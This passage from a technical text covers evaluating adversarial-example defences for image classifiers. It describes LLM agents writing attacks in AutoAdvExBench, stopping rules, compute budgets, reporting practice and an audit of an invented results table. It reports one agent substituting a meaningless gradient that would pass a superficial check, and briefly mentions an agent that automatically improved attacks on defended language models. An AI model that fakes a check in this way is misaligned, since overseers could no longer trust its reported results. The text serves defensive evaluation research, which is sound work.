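A search can only combine parts that someone has already programmed, whereas a language model can read a defence's code and write a new attack. Carlini and colleagues tested this ability in 2025 with their benchmark AutoAdvExBench. They selected 211 diverse defences with public code, but most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, for which Google researchers had rewritten the code to be short and easy to analyse.

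The language model runs as an agent that can read files, run code and react to the results. It receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return 1,000 altered images. The main measure of success is whether accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

This criterion is too strict for some defences and too lenient for others. To succeed against Carmon and colleagues' model, an agent would have to reduce accuracy below about 45%, but AutoAttack reduces it only to 59.53%. If that model is as robust as it appears, no agent could succeed. For another defence, an attack that lowers accuracy from 90% to 40% counts as a success even if a better attack would lower it to zero.

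General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built a four-stage agent. They ran it with different language models and counted how many of the 51 research implementations it got through each stage.

| Stage | GPT-4o | o1 | o3-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the classifier on an image | 12 | 18 | 14 | 15 | 31 |
| Make it differentiable | 9 | 14 | 12 | 12 | 22 |
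| Single-step attack | 6 | 9 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Multi-step attack | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 11 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 11 defences, or about 21%. Half of its 40 failures came at the first stage, before it had attacked anything. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an early version of TensorFlow, mostly because they kept calling functions that version lacks. These failures reflect trouble with old research code more than an inability to design attacks.

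The later stages are more relevant to Tramèr and colleagues' claim. Claude 3.7 Sonnet obtained a gradient for 22 defences and broke half of them. In one failed attempt, the agent replaced a blocked component's derivative with the gradient of the sum of the input pixels. This gradient is never zero, so it would pass a simple check, but it contains no information about the classifier. Carlini and colleagues report that when a gradient existed but was masked, the agent never repaired it correctly. Giving the models a published attack on the same defence made little difference.

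The agents did much better on the teaching code. The final version of the benchmark paper gives these success rates:

| Agent | Teaching code | Research code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | 87% | 37% |

The two single agents are almost equal on the teaching code, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many of the research defences. Testing agents only on tidy code would have hidden most of this improvement. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates probably understate what agents could do by late 2026.

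Agents may also be able to improve on known attacks. Crosley (2026), in *AI Agent Research*, describes second-hand an experiment in which an agent repeatedly modified and tested attacks on language models. Its best attack succeeded every time against a defended model, compared with 56% of the time for the best existing method. Attacks on language models change text instead of pixels, so this result may not carry over to image classifiers.

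### How much of the evaluator's work is automated

AutoAttack runs known attacks automatically, and in some cases it does as well as a specialist. One such case is ME-Net, a defence that deletes pixels at random and reconstructs the image from the rest. Its developers had attacked it with BPDA and many restarts but had not averaged over the randomness. Tramèr and colleagues averaged 40 gradients per step, which lowered robust accuracy from 35% to 15% for the ordinary version and from 50% to 32% for the adversarially trained one. Croce and Hein's randomised version of AutoAttack lowered it to 18.2% and 26.3% respectively, although the two groups may have tested different copies of the networks.

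Programs can do part of the diagnosis by detecting zero gradients, noisy losses, successful adversarial examples that the attack discarded, and runs that stopped before converging. Some of the repairs are also easy to automate, but Pintor and colleagues say that changing the loss to suit a defence is much harder. Their tests look for specific known faults, so they would miss a gradient that exists but leaves out part of the defence, as in the guided diffusion purifiers.

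Interpreting a result that the tools can't improve also takes judgement. When ME-Net's accuracy stayed at 15%, Tramèr and colleagues removed the reconstruction step and attacked the bare classifier. They could not reduce its accuracy below 10%, which surprised them because its developers had trained it without adversarial examples. The classifier was therefore slightly robust, and a better attack on the whole defence was unlikely to push accuracy much below 15%.

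Devising the change that a new defence needs is the least automated part. No single strategy works against every defence, which is a good reason not to rely on a fixed suite. But this doesn't show that a search or an agent must fail, so "cannot be automated" was too strong. Yao and colleagues claim only that their program automates much of the trial and error, and say that people still have to invent new kinds of attack. The published results for image classifiers support this division. Programs can now select among known losses, stand-ins and averaging methods, but when a defence works in a new way, an evaluator still has to read its code and decide what the attack should optimise.

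## Deciding when to stop and how to report the result

An evaluator can always try one more attack, so an evaluation needs a stopping point that other people can check. In a talk on their 2018 paper, Athalye and colleagues said the purpose of an evaluation is to fail to show that the defence is wrong. That failure is weak evidence for the defence unless the evaluator tried hard, and the rule below is one way to define how hard is enough.

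### A stopping rule

The evaluator can stop once the attack meets five conditions, in this order:

1. The gradient is correct. Backpropagation through the complete defence agrees with finite differences on about ten images. If it doesn't, the evaluator finds the component responsible and repairs its derivative, gives it a stand-in or averages over its randomness. A stand-in won't match finite differences, so the test there is whether steps along its gradient raise the real loss.
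2. The loss is consistent. The evaluator looks through the saved steps for each image. If a mislabelled version has a lower loss than a correctly labelled one, the loss ranks them wrongly. The remedy is to try the logit margin, or to write a loss that follows the defence's own decision rule.
3. Doubling the steps breaks no more images, and neither do new restarts. If more steps help, the evaluator checks that the steps are long enough and doubles again. If restarts help, the attack needs more of them, or a separate run for each wrong class.
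4. A different kind of attack, such as a gradient-free or transfer attack, breaks none of the surviving images. If it does break some, the evaluator counts them as broken and works out why the gradient attack missed them.
5. The attack passes a known-answer test, such as the planted adversarial examples of Zimmermann and colleagues. If it fails, it is too weak to support a claim about the real defence, and its gradient, loss or settings need more work.

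The order matters because an early fault can make a later condition look satisfied. For example, an attack with a zero gradient breaks no additional images when its step count doubles, so it appears to have converged. After any repair, the evaluator has to recheck the later conditions, since a new gradient or loss may need a different step size.

The fourth condition leaves some room for judgement, because a gradient-free attack may break an occasional image that a sound gradient attack misses. If it breaks one of 400 images that survived the gradient attack, the evaluator can count that image as broken and examine it, but if it breaks 20, the gradient attack needs to be fixed.

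If the standard planted-example test doesn't fit a defence, Zimmermann and colleagues ask the defence's developers to write their own. Carlini and colleagues suggest also checking a newly written attack against a known answer, by running it on defences that other researchers have already broken or on a model with a deliberate weakness.

Running out of compute does not meet any of the conditions for stopping. A 2018 defence by Xie and colleagues resized and padded each image at random. Their strongest attack left accuracy at 32.8%, and they dismissed an attack that covered more of the random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one using EOT, and accuracy fell to 0%. The developers of PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, ruled out an attack on the whole defence partly because of the computation it would take. They claimed 46% accuracy, and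 BPDA reduced it to 9%. An evaluator who lacks the compute for the next attack should say which condition has not been met.

### Spending a limited compute budget

Pintor and colleagues start with the tests that take the least compute. They check for missing and noisy gradients on ten random images, because either fault would make a run on the full test set useless. After the full run, they look for successful adversarial examples that the attack found but discarded, runs that stopped before converging, and attacks that failed to transfer, and they repeat the attack only on the affected images. If the attack still fails and these tests find no problem, they try an unbounded attack on ten images.

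Running many steps on a few images before attacking the full set also helps. If an evaluator can run five million gradient computations for 10,000 images, an even split gives each image 500 steps of one attack and leaves none for checking whether that attack is the right one. It is better to use the first million on 100 random images. Each image then gets 10,000 steps, enough for two losses with five starting points for each and 1,000 steps per run.

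If nearly all the successes in this pilot come within 100 steps, a 100-step run on the full set uses another million computations. If half the images survive that run, the remaining three million computations allow 600 more steps on each, which the evaluator can use to try new starting points, targets or losses.

Using the test images to choose attack settings does not invalidate the result, because a white-box attacker could do the same and anyone can check each adversarial example.

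For the later runs, restarts may be a better use of compute than extra steps. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) built sets of attacks with a program that repeatedly adds whatever improves the result most per query (one forward or backward pass through the model). For ℓ∞ attacks, the program allocated 45% of the queries to restarts when the budget was 4,000 per image, and 72.5% when it was 12,000. The main runs of their version of Auto-PGD stayed at 700 queries, or about 350 steps, at every budget.

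They tested the 12,000-query set on 13 models that the program had not used. On ten of them, it matched AutoAttack or beat it by less than one point on their measure of attack quality. All the models had some form of adversarial training, so this division of compute may not suit a defence that masks its gradients.

### Counting the worst result for each image

Suppose a model labels 100 images correctly before any attack. Attack A makes it mislabel images 1 to 40, which leaves a robust accuracy of 60%. Attack B makes it mislabel images 31 to 60, which leaves 70%. Together the attacks succeed on images 1 to 60, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 40%.

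A white-box attacker can run both attacks on an image and use whichever works, so the evaluator should count the image as broken if either attack breaks it. Reporting only the stronger attack would give a robust accuracy of 60%, and averaging the two figures would give 65%, which is even further from the correct figure.

Let $s_a(x)$ be 1 if the model still labels image $x$ correctly after attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. For $n$ images,

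$$\frac1n\sum_x\min_a s_a(x)\ \le\ \min_a\frac1n\sum_x s_a(x).$$

The left side takes the worst result for each image and then averages, which gives 40%. The right side averages first and then picks the strongest attack, which gives 60%. The two are equal only when one attack breaks every image that any other attack breaks.

The overlap also helps an evaluator decide when to stop. Attack B broke 20 of the 60 images that survived attack A, so an evaluator who had run only A was not close to finished.

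For a randomised defence, the evaluator should score the saved images with fresh random numbers before combining attacks. Otherwise, each added attack introduces more errors due to chance.

Carlini and colleagues point out that counting this way also prevents a common confusion, in which one defence does better under one attack and a second does better under another. Each defence gets a single figure, and the figures are comparable if the threat model is the same.

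The same idea works for attacks that look for the smallest successful change. For each image, Scionis and colleagues keep the smallest distance that any attack finds. If one attack succeeds at a distance of 9 and another at 6, the image counts as broken at every budget of 6 or more. Sorting the images by this distance gives robust accuracy at every budget without running a separate attack for each budget.

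### What the report should contain

| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Threat model | It determines which later attacks would refute the claim. |
| Accuracy on unchanged images | A defence can cost more accuracy on ordinary images than its users can accept. For a detector, readers also need the rate of false rejections. |
| Loss | The same attack can fail with one loss and break every image with another. |
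| Step size | Together with the step count, it shows whether the attack could cross the perturbation budget. |
| Accuracy at each step count | The curve shows whether the attack was still improving when it ended. |
| Restarts | Ten starts make a stronger attack than one with the same number of steps. |
| Accuracy at each budget | High accuracy at very large budgets exposes a failing attack. |
| Failed attempts | They show which weaknesses the evaluator looked for, and other researchers can avoid repeating them or spot a mistake. |
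| Code and weights | Other researchers can attack the same model instead of a reconstruction. |

Athalye and colleagues give an example of a complete claim: 90% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031 against an attacker with full white-box access. A reader can test that claim, whereas "robust to PGD" omits almost all the details a reader would need to test it.

A report should also name the attack's software library and version, because implementations of the same attack can perform very differently. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks by how close each came to the best result from all of them combined. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library, AdvLib, and 26% in another, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. The paper attributes such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. The report should also give the total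 number of forward and backward passes, because some attacks restart internally and use far more compute than their step count suggests.

The curve of accuracy against budget also matters when comparing defences. When Scionis and colleagues varied the ℓ∞ budget, all ten of their ImageNet models moved by at least two places in AutoAttack's ranking. They propose a score based on the area under each model's curve, so that the ranking no longer depends on one chosen budget. That score depends on which other models are compared, and it counts robustness at budgets outside a defence's stated threat model. A reader checking a claim at 8/255 still needs the curve.

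Releasing code saves other evaluators a lot of work. Carlini and colleagues report that the team that re-evaluated the 2018 defences spent five times longer rebuilding them than attacking them. They also ask developers to include a one-line command that runs the complete defence on an image, since code written for fast evaluation may not run all of it.

Carlini and colleagues also advise against a huge table of similar attacks. A shorter table of different attacks, each adapted to the defence, is more informative. When the table includes earlier defences, it should give their accuracy under the strongest published attack. If a defence was first reported at 99% accuracy and later work reduced that to 80%, the table should use 80%.

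### The limits of a checklist

Carlini and colleagues describe their 2019 checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient", so a good defence can also fail to satisfy some items. Madry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the strongest defences known at the time, did not satisfy them all. Each item is included because it would have revealed a flaw in several real evaluations, but Carlini and colleagues warn readers not to follow the list mechanically or use it to decide whether someone else's evaluation is good enough. The stopping rule above has the same limit, since it covers only known ways for an attack to fail.

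*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites the checklist's advice to use adaptive attacks, use diverse attacks and verify convergence, and describes AutoAttack as a popular response to it. The study runs AutoAttack on 1,024 images at several budgets. AutoAttack provides diverse attacks, but it is a fixed suite, not an adaptive attack. The study also says AutoAttack checks convergence automatically, but AutoAttack's Auto-PGD runs end after 100 steps even if the loss is still rising.

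### Auditing a results table

The results below are invented. They describe a defence tested on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, except in the last row. The 20-step result comes from the first half of the 40-step run. The developers claim a robust accuracy of 61%.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 62% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 61% |
| Gradient-free attack | 54% |
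| PGD, no effective limit on changes | 9% |

Going from 20 to 40 steps broke ten more images, so the attack had not quite converged, but doubling the steps again might well gain little. This nearly flat curve does not establish robustness, because both PGD rows use the same gradient and loss. If either is faulty, 40 steps will miss much the same images as 20.

The gradient-free attack leaves 540 images correctly classified, while PGD leaves 610, so it must have broken at least 70 images that PGD missed. Those adversarial examples are within the budget, so the claim of 61% is false.

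The combined figure could be well below 54%. Of the 880 images that the model classified correctly before any attack, PGD broke 270 and the gradient-free attack broke 340. If the 340 include all of the 270, 540 images survive both attacks. If the two groups don't overlap, only 270 survive, and robust accuracy is at most 27%. The developers could calculate the combined figure from their saved results without running another attack.

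With no limit on the perturbation, accuracy should fall to zero, not just to the 10% expected from random guessing among ten classes. The 9% in the last row therefore means that PGD failed on 90 images for which adversarial examples certainly exist. This alone would be weaker evidence about 8/255, but the gradient-free result shows that PGD also fails at that budget.

The evidence supports a sentence like this:

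> Robust accuracy is at most 54% on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, against an attacker with full knowledge of the defence and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. PGD failed on at least 70 images that a gradient-free attack broke, so a repaired attack will probably lower this figure.

The table does not show that the defence is useless. Zimmermann and colleagues compare a flawed evaluation to a proof with a mistake in it, which leaves the theorem unproven but not necessarily false. The developers next need to examine the 70 or more images that PGD missed, repair the attack and recheck the five conditions. The final figure may be much lower than 54%. On thermometer encoding, the repaired gradient attack lowered accuracy much further than the transfer attack that had revealed the problem.
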